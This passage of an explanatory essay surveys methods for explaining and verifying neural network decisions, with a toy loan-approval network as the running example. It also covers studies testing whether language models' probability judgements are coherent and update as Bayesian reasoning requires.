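The third row is also why most tools don't look for the smallest set. For the lender's applicant with all four points, {low debt, no past default, district D} guarantees the loan, and dropping any of the three facts would lose that guarantee. {Income, low debt} also guarantees it with only two facts. Both sets are minimal, but only the second is the smallest possible. A set such as {income, low debt, district D} is sound but not minimal, because it guarantees the loan but includes a fact she doesn't need. The usual single pass through the facts finds a minimal set, and stopping it early still leaves a sound one.

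### Bounds before cases

Gomes and colleagues avoid many solver calls by calculating with intervals. For the input (0.7, 0.2), their small network outputs o₁ = 1.4 and o₂ = 0.4, so it predicts class 1. To find out whether x₂ matters, we keep x₁ at 0.7 and let x₂ take any value in its range. Then h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. So o₁ is at least 1.1 and o₂ is at most 1.0, which means the prediction is class 1 for every value of x₂ in its range.

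Intervals can fail to establish such guarantees, though they never give a false one. Class 1 always leads by 2h₂, which is at least 0.4 here, but the intervals guarantee a lead of only 0.1 because they allow h₁ to be low in one output and high in the other at the same time. If x₁ is 0.6, the output intervals overlap, and the solver has to determine whether the guarantee holds. But the intervals still show that the input to h₂ is at least 0.1, so the solver doesn't need a case split for h₂. Queiroz and colleagues also simplify the constraints by dividing the input ranges into slices.

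Gomes and colleagues compared their method with the original method by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, which gives the same explanations. With six layers of 12 neurons and 64 inputs, the average time per case fell from about 19 to 2 seconds. With six layers of eight neurons and the 784 pixels of a digit image, it fell from about 460 to 126 seconds. For some smaller networks, the new method was slower. For those digit images, the solver used only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds spent on 20 cases, although Gomes and colleagues write that the extra steps add little overhead. Nearly all the remaining time must have gone into computing bounds and rewriting constraints, so a better implementation might help more than a faster solver.

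### Shrinking the network

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network itself by merging neurons that behave similarly. They account for the differences between merged neurons with an interval, so the smaller network outputs ranges that always contain the original outputs. If the lowest value for the chosen class is above the highest value for every other class, the facts are sufficient for the original network too. If not, they look for a counterexample and run it through the original network. If the counterexample doesn't hold there, they split some of the merged neurons and repeat the check.

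The method started with 10 percent of the neurons and added more as needed. This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on a digit network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and from about six and a half hours to just under three on a network for traffic signs. Anchors, a popular tool that tests explanations on random samples, took about a second or less per image, but only 25 percent of its explanations were sufficient for digits and 3 percent for photographs of common objects.

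*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately isn't enough, for the same reason that Anna would still get her loan without her low debt or without her address, but not without both. FAME therefore calculates the most that changing each feature could help another class, and frees features as long as these amounts add up to no more than the chosen class's lead. Anna's lead is 1.5. The amounts are 2 for her income, 1 each for her debt and her address, and 0 for her past default, because its absence would only help her. FAME could free the default and the debt but not the address as well, which leaves {income, district D}.

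In a real network, the costs come from linear bounds that may be too cautious. FAME starts by allowing only a few pixels to vary, which tightens the bounds, and recalculates them after each batch.

For a small convolutional network that reads digits, FAME kept 122 pixels on average and took 5.6 seconds. VERIX+, a leading tool that uses exact checks, kept 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. FAME's sets are guaranteed to be sound but not minimal. They were still smaller here than VERIX+'s minimal sets, which depend on the order in which VERIX+ frees pixels. On one of the four networks, FAME's sets were larger than VERIX+'s.

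The largest network Boumazouza and colleagues tested classifies photographs of 1,024 pixels and has five convolutional and two linear layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME freed an average of 476 pixels in about 32 minutes and kept the other 548, more than half the image. For the full procedure, they report an average of only 241 freed pixels, although its additional steps should only free more. They don't explain the discrepancy.

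### Following the neurons that are on

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) start from the pattern of neurons that are on and off for the input being explained. One version has the solver try this pattern first, which saves time without changing the guarantee. Another fixes the pattern and adds it to the explanation as a condition.

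In the small network, both hidden units are on for the input (0.7, 0.2), and h₂ is on only if x₁ is greater than x₂. With both units on, o₁ equals 2x₁ and o₂ equals 2x₂. The explanation is therefore "x₁ is greater than x₂". It covers every input that gets class 1, while the ordinary sufficient set, {x₁ = 0.7}, covers far fewer.

Restricting the pattern by fixing neurons produced broader explanations in a test on networks that predict heart attack risk. Every explanation from the version that only guided the solver lay within the corresponding explanation from the version with fixed neurons. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that this is because the simpler constraints are easier to generalise.

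The tests covered networks with up to 14 layers and 50 neurons per hidden layer. The direct encoding never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing all neurons still led to timeouts on some deep image networks. A hybrid version usually avoided these timeouts by not fixing the neurons that switch on or off between the image and a similar one from another class.

| Method | Network | Inputs | Allowed change to free inputs | Explanation | Time per case |
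|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 784 | Full range | Size not reported | About 126 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | 2 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 1,024 pixels | 0.001 | 308 pixels | Limit of 1,000 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers | 1,024 pixels | 2/255, or about 0.008 | About 548 pixels | About 32 minutes |
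| Kolárik and colleagues | Up to 14 layers, 50 neurons per hidden layer | Up to 3,072 | Full range | A formula, possibly megabytes long | Limit of 15 minutes; some runs unfinished |

The allowed change matters as much as the size of the network. Digital photographs usually store brightness in 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 doesn't reach the next one. If the network uses that scale, the guarantee in the second row covers no other photograph that could be stored in this format. When Bassan and colleagues tested images of digits, raising the allowed change from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation size from 59 pixels to 219.

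Exact analysis looks more practical for forms with few questions. Kolárik and colleagues' medical networks had 13 or 15 inputs and up to eight layers, and the new encodings handled them far better than the direct one within a five-minute limit. A lender that asks a dozen questions could plausibly use such a method, though it would still need software to turn a formula that takes up megabytes into something an applicant could read.

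SmartCredit has about as many neurons as Bassan and colleagues' digit network, but Lucie's file contains some 100,000 numbers. A single check on the digit network took roughly a quarter of a second. At that rate, one pass through her file would take about seven hours. Her facts could also vary over their full range, which makes each check harder.

### Rounding and solver errors

Most of these guarantees are about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after every step, so a property proved for the exact network can fail when the network runs on a computer. Even the order of addition can matter. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.6, and an applicant's three points are worth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In exact arithmetic her score is 0.6, so the lender rejects her. A computer using standard double precision gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds the numbers from left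 to right, so the lender approves her. If it adds the last two first, it gets 0.6 and the lender rejects her.

Solvers can reason about rounded arithmetic directly, but Kolárik and colleagues note that this is much harder. A simpler precaution is to require a lead larger than any possible rounding error, similar to how Chagas and colleagues require a minimum confidence.

The solver can also make mistakes. Gomes and colleagues use a commercial optimiser, and such programs round their calculations and allow tiny violations of the constraints. We can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but if the solver reports that none exists, we have to trust it or ask for a proof. Kolárik and colleagues' solver produces proofs that a separate program could in principle check, which would suit an outsider who doesn't trust the bank's software. Even a checked proof would apply only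 to the network with exact arithmetic.

### Language models

The largest of Bassan and colleagues' networks in the table has about 4.2 million weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small language model that Hornischer and Leitgeb studied, has about half a billion, and the models behind commercial chatbots are much larger.

A network's architecture can be an obstacle as well as its size. Transformers multiply activations by each other and use exponentials, so they don't become linear when we fix which neurons are on. The four constraints for a ReLU unit therefore can't describe them exactly. We can still calculate bounds, but these become looser with every layer, as FAME's did on its deepest network.

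Text inputs cause another problem because one word can't gradually change into another. FAME can treat each possible word as a separate number between 0 and 1, but the guarantee must then also hold for mixtures of words that nobody could type.

Bassan and colleagues explained a small text classifier, trained on medical safety data, in 0.66 seconds. The classifier was the only language benchmark in an annual competition for verification tools. It receives each sentence as a list of numbers, and the explanations consisted of about seven of those numbers on average, so they didn't identify any words. For a model that writes text, researchers usually have to test a proposed reconstruction on examples because they cannot prove it correct for every input.

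## How can one tell whether a reconstruction is true of the network?

Suppose the bank gives Lucie a set of rules that reproduces SmartCredit's score for every file anyone has tried. She could object that other rules would reproduce those scores equally well. Here are two sets of rules that agree with the toy lender on all 16 applicants:

| | Points rule | District rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate steps | "Some": at least one of low debt, no past default and district D. "All": all three. | "Strict": a steady income, and low debt or no past default. "Lenient": a steady income, or both low debt and no past default. |
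| Decision | Approve if the applicant has a steady income and Some is true, or if All is true. | Approve if Strict is true, or if Lenient is true and the applicant lives in district D. |

Ben gets his loan under both rules. He qualifies under the points rule because he has an income and one other good point. He fails the strict standard in the district rule and qualifies only because people in district D face a lenient one, which an auditor would find alarming. But low debt, no past default and the address all have the same weight, so we could write a similar rule in which debt, instead of the address, decides which standard applies. The lender itself adds up weights rather than following any of these rules, and none of its numbers stands for Some, All, Strict or Lenient.

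An analyst could still claim that one of them does. If we change the three weights of 1 to 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001, every decision stays the same, but no two of the 16 applicants have the same score. The analyst can list the scores of everyone who meets the strict standard and declare that they mean "Strict". She can make another list for "Some", and a third for "has an odd number of good points", which has nothing to do with the decision.

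If an analyst can freely choose what each state of a system means, she can read almost any inference into almost any system. Philosophers call this the triviality objection and have long used it against the idea that the mind is a computer program. It is also why Odense and d'Avila Garcez want to restrict the maps from network states to possible worlds.

The objection applies only to claims about the steps between input and decision, so it doesn't affect sufficient sets. The points rule and the district rule both have 100 percent fidelity, but neither is faithful to the lender.

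### Rules extracted from trained networks

Researchers have been extracting rules from networks since the 1990s. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how early methods searched for informative combinations of input values, grouped the activations of hidden neurons, and built up rules layer by layer. The datasets were small, and the result was usually a single set of rules resembling a decision tree, a flow chart of questions. For the toy lender, a tree that starts with income gives the points rule, and one that starts with the district gives the district rule. Geng and colleagues write that the extracted rules were often unfaithful to the network and that the methods work poorly on deep networks. Many later researchers therefore settled for explaining single decisions.

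In *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues connected a network's activations to human concepts. They used XTRAINS, a set of pictures of trains, and three networks that each recognise one type of train. For each concept, such as "long train", they trained a small network, called a mapping network, to predict from the main network's activations whether the concept applies.

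In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite combined the mapping networks with an existing theory of trains. If the mapping networks identify a train as both long and a freight train, the theory implies that it is a long freight train and therefore of type B. A program then presents these steps as the justification for the network's answer. The justifications were entirely correct in 85.5, 94.2 and 90.6 percent of cases for the three networks.

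A year later, instead of supplying the theory, the group had a program work one out from the concepts and the networks' answers. The resulting theories agreed with the networks in 98.7 to 99.7 percent of cases on average. When the group allowed only concepts about single wagons, average agreement was still between 94.6 and 98.2 percent, but the theories looked quite different. A type A train had been described as "a war train or an empty train". Now it was described as a train with both a passenger car and a reinforced car, or with neither a passenger car nor a freight wagon. Both descriptions can be true, since a train with a passenger car and a reinforced car counts as a war train.

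These figures are weak evidence of how the networks work inside. The first induced theory was almost identical to the one that defines the types of train in the dataset. The output of any network that classifies the trains well will match that theory, whatever steps the network takes.

The mapping networks provide better evidence. They were most accurate for concepts that mattered to the original network's task, and often needed very few activations. For example, 4 out of 10,480 were enough to recognise a war train with 99.3 percent accuracy. So the information is in the original network, but we don't know whether that network uses those four activations to reach its answer. Finding out would require changing them and checking whether the answer changes as well.

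Geng and colleagues start from the neurons instead. Their method, NeuroLogic, finds neurons that behave the same way for nearly all inputs of a class, then finds the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to them. It gives each contributing neuron a threshold, so that the statement "the activation is above the threshold" is either true or false for each input. It then learns from data which combinations of these statements go with which class.

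The statements start out without names. For large image networks, Geng and colleagues find regions of a picture whose removal makes a statement false, and have a person name what the regions show. One resulting rule is that the image network ResNet recognises a dog by its nose, legs and ears. Removing a region shows that the statement depends on something in it, but the region around a nose also contains fur, so the person may have named the wrong feature. Thresholds also discard information, since an activation just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it.

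### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction tests the intermediate steps of a reconstruction. The analyst writes her reconstruction as an algorithm with named steps and assigns each step to a part of the network. She runs both the algorithm and the network on two inputs. She then copies the value of one step from the algorithm's second run into its first, does the same with the matching part of the network, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the outputs agree.

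Two more hypothetical lenders each have two hidden neurons. In the points lender, the hidden neurons compute Some and All, and the output neuron also receives the applicant's income. In the district lender, they compute Strict and Lenient, and the output neuron also receives the district. Both make the same 16 decisions as the original lender.

Carla has a steady income and nothing else in her favour, so both lenders reject her. We then copy the values of the two hidden neurons from Ben's run into Carla's. In the points lender, this changes Some from false to true, and Carla gets her loan. In the district lender, Ben and Carla both meet the lenient standard and fail the strict one, so the swap changes nothing and the lender still rejects her. The swap therefore distinguishes two lenders that make the same decision on every loan file.

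In a trained network, a step of the inference rarely has its own neuron. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a map from a layer's activations to a new set of numbers and checks whether some of those numbers behave as the step should. Their maps are linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of activations. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption, but networks seem to store some concepts in more complicated ways.

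Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map can take any form. They proved that some map will then align a network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
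- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the activations identify the input, just as the 16 different scores identified the lender's applicants. The third ensures that, whatever output the algorithm gives after a swap, some activations produce it. The map itself can therefore compute the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

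The researchers also tried to learn maps for real networks, including language models from the Pythia family. The models were given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango, and had to complete "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. The models with 160 and 410 million weights learned this task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not.

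A flexible nonlinear map could align the algorithm with models of every size. Accuracy reached 100 percent even for untrained models with random weights. These models can't complete the sentence, so the success must come largely from the map.

Linear maps were more informative. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. It was sometimes higher, though, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer itself. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low, and a map that works only for familiar names hasn't captured a general step of inference.

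In another task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50 percent accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small for it. In practice, a nonlinear map can't always make an arbitrary algorithm fit, but a high score alone is still weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

### Many explanations for one small network

A network can have many explanations even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts that still compute the whole function when the rest of the network is removed.

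They found 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or", for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Each reading assigns one gate to one neuron. They also started from two given algorithms, used swaps to look for them in the network, and found 159 perfect matches. The matches included both algorithms, even though the two reach the answer by different steps.

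Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 for two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These networks are tiny, but in a larger one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear.

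One remedy they discuss is to prefer the smallest circuit, but they doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Another is a stricter test that also requires evidence that the neurons an explanation omits make no difference. A third is to use several different kinds of test, since an explanation that passed them all would be more trustworthy still.

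The experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest further precautions. Analysts can use only linear maps if they have independent reasons to expect linear representations. They can test a map on inputs that differ in relevant ways from those used to learn it, such as new names. They can also run the whole procedure on an untrained network. If the score is just as high, it is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

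Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each one helps people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but in a dispute about a loan, the auditor needs to know whether the surviving explanations agree on the disputed point. She can establish that Ben's address made a difference just by changing it and running the lender again. But she hasn't proved that the lender applies a separate standard to people from district D if some of the surviving explanations contain no such standard.

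### Building in the rules

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by combining networks with symbols and rules from the start. They argue that such "neuro-symbolic" models are more transparent because people can understand the symbolic part. In *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, Lappin doubts this for models in which engineers inject the symbols into the network itself through its architecture or training data.

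Injection rarely improves performance much. Language models that received information about sentence structure, for example, mostly gained 1 to 2 percentage points on standard tests. As for transparency, Lappin points out that these models still use nonlinear functions such as ReLU, so in most cases we can't work out what a layer's output means from the meanings of its parts. If an engineer labels a neuron "low debt", we still have to test whether the trained network uses that neuron to represent low debt.

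Lappin is more hopeful about models that keep the neural network and the logic program separate. In one such system, FFNSL, a network recognises features in images, an interface labels them, and a logic program learns rules from the labels. One of its tasks was to recognise valid sudoku grids. FFNSL needed much less training data than ordinary networks, and people can read its rules. Lappin thinks such systems could lead to greater transparency, though he calls their advantage over networks with injected symbols a conjecture.

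In this design, the rules are faithful because the logic program uses them to make the decision, whereas Leite and colleagues' mapping networks find concepts in a network that makes its decisions without using the theory. But the logic program's premises still come from a neural network. If that network misclassifies a 3 as an 8, the program draws a valid conclusion from a false premise.

### From concepts to propositions

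Chalmers argues that finding concepts in a network isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we find a complete proposition, we still don't know the system's attitude towards it. Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents members of some group as often being denied loans. The system could be modelling the world as it is, or it could have those refusals as a goal.

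He distinguishes two kinds of evidence for what a state represents. One is information, meaning what the state correlates with, and the other is use, meaning how it affects later processing and behaviour. Many philosophical theories of mental content rely on one or both. Hornischer and Leitgeb measure information with reason strengths and test use with interventions.

Chalmers finds that each current method provides only part of what he wants. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, is an additional network that translates activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers applied one with 34 million units to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable. When they amplified the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The units mostly correspond to concepts, so a list of the active ones doesn't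 show how those concepts combine into claims.

Other researchers edit a fact stored in a network. After one such edit, a model continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" and advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed how the model completes certain sentences, but it is doubtful whether it changed a belief about where the tower is.

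A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect information in a network's activations, and it can detect whole propositions. For example, in a network that plays the board game Othello, probes can detect whether there is a black tile on a given square. When researchers changed the activations to represent a white tile there, the network made moves that suited the changed board, so it also used this information.

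However, each of these probes covers only one claim, and researchers can train it only if they know when that claim is true. Feng and colleagues got further in 2024 with probes that find names and countries and then determine which belong together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". None of these methods yet extends clearly to goals or probabilities, which a full log of a system's attitudes would have to include.

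More recent work examines how language models keep track of who did what. *Dog bites man* and *man bites dog* contain the same concepts, so a model needs a way to mark which one is the subject. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats the representation of a sentence as a sum of pairs, each joining a role, such as subject, to the word that fills it. Probes calculated from this structure were about as accurate as trained ones on simple sentences, and failed in similar places. The same word representations worked in probes for different roles, which suggests that "dog" contributes something constant in both sentences.

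*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also reports evidence that the model uses the information it encodes. The paper locates the activations that encode which person stands in which relation, and changing them changes the model's answers. In some tests, the text implies that the CEO is female, and the method recovers this link despite the stereotype that CEOs are men. The location of the information shifts between contexts, but a fixed adjustment largely corrects for this shift. Both findings support Chalmers's view that models represent structured claims, although only for short texts and simple relations.

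Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are sceptical of looking for beliefs and desires inside a model. They consider the methods that match internal features or circuits to such attitudes too fragile, and want to ground interpretability in behaviour. The failed edit about Rome supports them, since only further questions revealed how little had changed. But behaviour alone can't distinguish the points lender from the district lender. It also fits several combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, a lender that turns down a group might predict that its members won't repay, or it might aim to exclude them.

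Chalmers accepts that a purely computational description may predict a system's behaviour better than one in terms of attitudes. He defends talk of attitudes because it can give reasons that people understand and reveal patterns that are hard to see in a list of activations. He also concedes that what a state represents may depend on the system's environment. If it does, the interpreter needs to know more than the weights and activations.

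*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) goes further and denies that language models have degrees of belief in propositions. On this view, their probabilities belong to particular phrasings, and similarity between texts takes the place of logical consequence. A proposition stays the same when someone rewords or translates it, so a degree of belief in it should also stay the same. According to this position paper, a pure language model would refute the view if its degrees of belief remained coherent under paraphrase and translation and were consistent with one another across everything they entail.

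## Do trained networks reason as logic and probability theory require?

Training doesn't directly reward this kind of coherence. It rewards accurate predictions. Classifiers and language models usually learn by reducing their log loss, which is −ln q when the network gave probability q to what actually happened. Suppose 70 percent of the applicants with a certain file repay their loans. A network that gives each of them a probability q of repaying then has an average loss of

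−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.7. If the question is whether they will fail to repay, the same calculation gives 0.3. The two best answers add up to 1. A network with the lowest possible loss on every such question would therefore be coherent, because true frequencies obey the laws of probability.

Real networks never reach that minimum. The loss also adds up errors on individual questions, so it includes no extra penalty when a network's answers to "Will Ben repay?" and "Will Ben fail to repay?" are inconsistent.

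Language models have a further problem because they learn to predict text. Even a perfect predictor of text could give "yes" a probability of 0.6 after both questions about Ben, if people who write either question usually then answer it with yes. These probabilities would be coherent as predictions of text but not as degrees of belief about Ben.

### Calibrated but incoherent

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, half of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.5 should be true. Suppose a model answers three separate questions about each borrower, who will either pay on time, pay late or default:

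| Statement | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pays late | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defaults | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both borrowers pay on time. Two of the four statements that the model gave a probability of 0.5 are true, and both statements that it gave a probability of 0 are false. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, and would still be over thousands of such pairs. But exactly one of the three statements must be true of each borrower, so each column should add up to 1.

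A bettor could exploit these answers. If the model treats its probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 euro when a statement is true, it will pay 1.50 euros for the three tickets on Anna, and exactly one of them will pay out. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if those probabilities violate the axioms of probability theory.

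Incoherent probabilities can cause trouble even when nobody bets on them. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that if software acts on an incoherent model's probabilities, the action can depend on whether someone phrased the question positively or negatively. A calibration test that uses only one phrasing can't detect this.

Many models aren't calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which the confidence of commercial language models exceeded their accuracy on average.

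### From probabilities to beliefs

A reconstruction in logic needs premises that the system either accepts or doesn't, and even coherent probabilities don't determine which ones it accepts. Treating every claim above a probability threshold as accepted doesn't solve this, because the lottery paradox shows that those claims can contradict each other.

The toy lender leads to a similar problem if the threshold for belief is 0.8. If its eight possible applicants with a steady income are equally likely, "at least one other point" and "not all three" each have a probability of 7/8, because each description fits seven applicants. Only six applicants fit both, and 6/8 is below the threshold. Someone who uses the threshold therefore believes each claim but not their conjunction. Her probabilities are coherent, but her beliefs violate the rule And, which holds even in the weakest of Leitgeb's systems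 for nonmonotonic inference.

Leitgeb's repair is the stability theory of belief. It lets someone believe a claim outright only if its probability would remain high after she learned anything compatible with her beliefs. In its simplest version, a set X of possible worlds is stable if

P(X | Y) > 1/2 for every Y that overlaps X and has a probability above 0.

The believer chooses a stable set of worlds as her strongest belief, and she believes every claim that is true in all of those worlds. If two claims are each true in all of them, their conjunction is too, so And always holds. A set with probability below 1 is stable exactly when each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined.

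Suppose an observer only wants to know how many of the other three points an applicant has. She distinguishes "none" (1/8), "one or two" (6/8) and "all three" (1/8). "One or two" is stable because its probability, 6/8, is greater than the 2/8 for the other two answers combined. She can therefore believe it, along with "at least one" and "not all three". In effect, the theory has lowered her threshold from 0.8 to 0.75, just enough for her to believe "one or two", which follows from the other two beliefs.

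If she distinguishes all eight applicants instead, she changes how she divides up the possibilities but none of her probabilities. Each applicant has a probability of 1/8. A set that leaves out even one applicant isn't stable, because no applicant inside it is more probable than the 1/8 left outside. The only stable set therefore contains all eight, so she can believe only what is certain.

Critics object that how we divide up the possibilities shouldn't determine what a rational person believes. A defender can reply that people always reason about some limited question, which fixes the relevant possibilities. That is reasonable for people, but anyone who interprets a network must still choose which possibilities to distinguish. If she treats every possible loan file as a separate world, no small group of worlds is likely to outweigh the rest, and the network will have almost no beliefs.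 If she groups the files, the beliefs she finds will depend partly on her grouping. In his talk *A Theory of Rational Belief* (2017), Leitgeb hoped that his theory might help to interpret the dynamics of neural networks through logical rules, but it would still need a justified way of choosing the worlds.

### Tests of probability judgements

The first results on language models were mixed. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained T5 models, an older type of language model, on synthetic texts. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent overall at first, but gradually became coherent as the models trained on texts they had generated themselves. This self-training also seemed to help them adjust their degrees of belief in related claims when given new evidence.

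Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested large language models that had no such special training. They checked the models' answers against equations that all coherent probabilities satisfy, and found that the answers deviated systematically, as people's do. When they asked about the same event repeatedly, the models also gave varying answers in a humanlike pattern, with the most variation for events of moderate probability.

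Coherence tests are especially useful for forecasts because they can be run before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. One check requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

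They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts under a standard set of market rules. If a model gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation, this profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero if p and q add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the limit for passing. For 0.89 and 0.01 the sum is also off by 0.1, but the score is about 0.06 because the same error raises it more when a probability is near 0 or 1.

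More coherent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program optimised for, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate.

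Filbry and colleagues asked newer models about future events and looked for Dutch books. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. One rule is that an event can't be more probable than another event it implies. For instance, a film can't be more likely to be rated at least 95 percent than at least 90 percent.

When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions of a scenario were in the same chat, the share of scenarios with a violation fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell sharply for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. Thirty scenarios is a small sample, but such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

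Li and colleagues tested how much the method of asking matters. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 short cases, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it was true that the label applied, and whether it was true that it did not.

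They measured Qwen's probabilities both by how likely its first word was to be "yes" rather than "no" and by asking it to write down a probability.

| System | Average error in the sum of the two answers | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs | "No" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

For the label "entailment", the first-word method gave an average probability of 0.11 to the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 to the claim that it didn't.

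Jev did better, but its errors were about five times larger than the random variation in its answers to identical requests would explain. The errors also accumulated, so the probabilities it gave for the three labels in three separate questions added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

Qwen ran without its reasoning mode in this test, so the results don't show what language models in general can do. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

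Demanding exact coherence would be pointless. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) required four inequalities to hold to within a hundred-millionth, and at most 0.206 percent of cases passed for any model and subject. People would hardly do better, so the size of the errors matters more than whether they occur. Coherence is also not enough. Li and colleagues note that a system passes all their checks if it gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every negated label 2/3, even though these probabilities carry no information about the case.

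### Learning from evidence

Probability theory also constrains how beliefs change. If someone updates by conditional probability, she can't expect evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Suppose she thinks that a coin of unknown bias has a 60 percent chance of landing heads on the next toss. If she would raise this figure to 64 percent after heads, she must lower it to 54 percent after tails, because 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in 2024, when they tested language models on simple synthetic data.

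*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all trained only to predict text. The larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely when they updated their probabilities on new evidence. Nobody had trained these models to be truthful or coherent, so some agreement with the theorem can apparently come from learning to predict text well.

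Filbry and colleagues tested longer sequences of updates in two settings. In the first, a model narrowed down an unknown animal in the game Twenty Questions, and they compared its final probabilities with those implied by its own judgement of each answer. In the second, which used invented proteins, they gave the model the starting probabilities, the rules by which each of eight protein classes produces test results, and the results themselves. The correct probabilities can be calculated from this information, and no model could have memorised them.

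Without reasoning, all five models tested failed in both settings, including the fairly recent Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B. On average, the probability they gave to the correct answer ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian who chose her own questions and tests. Newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability.

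The three models with a reasoning mode improved greatly when Filbry and colleagues switched it on. In the simpler protein world, their answers were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In Twenty Questions, it remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

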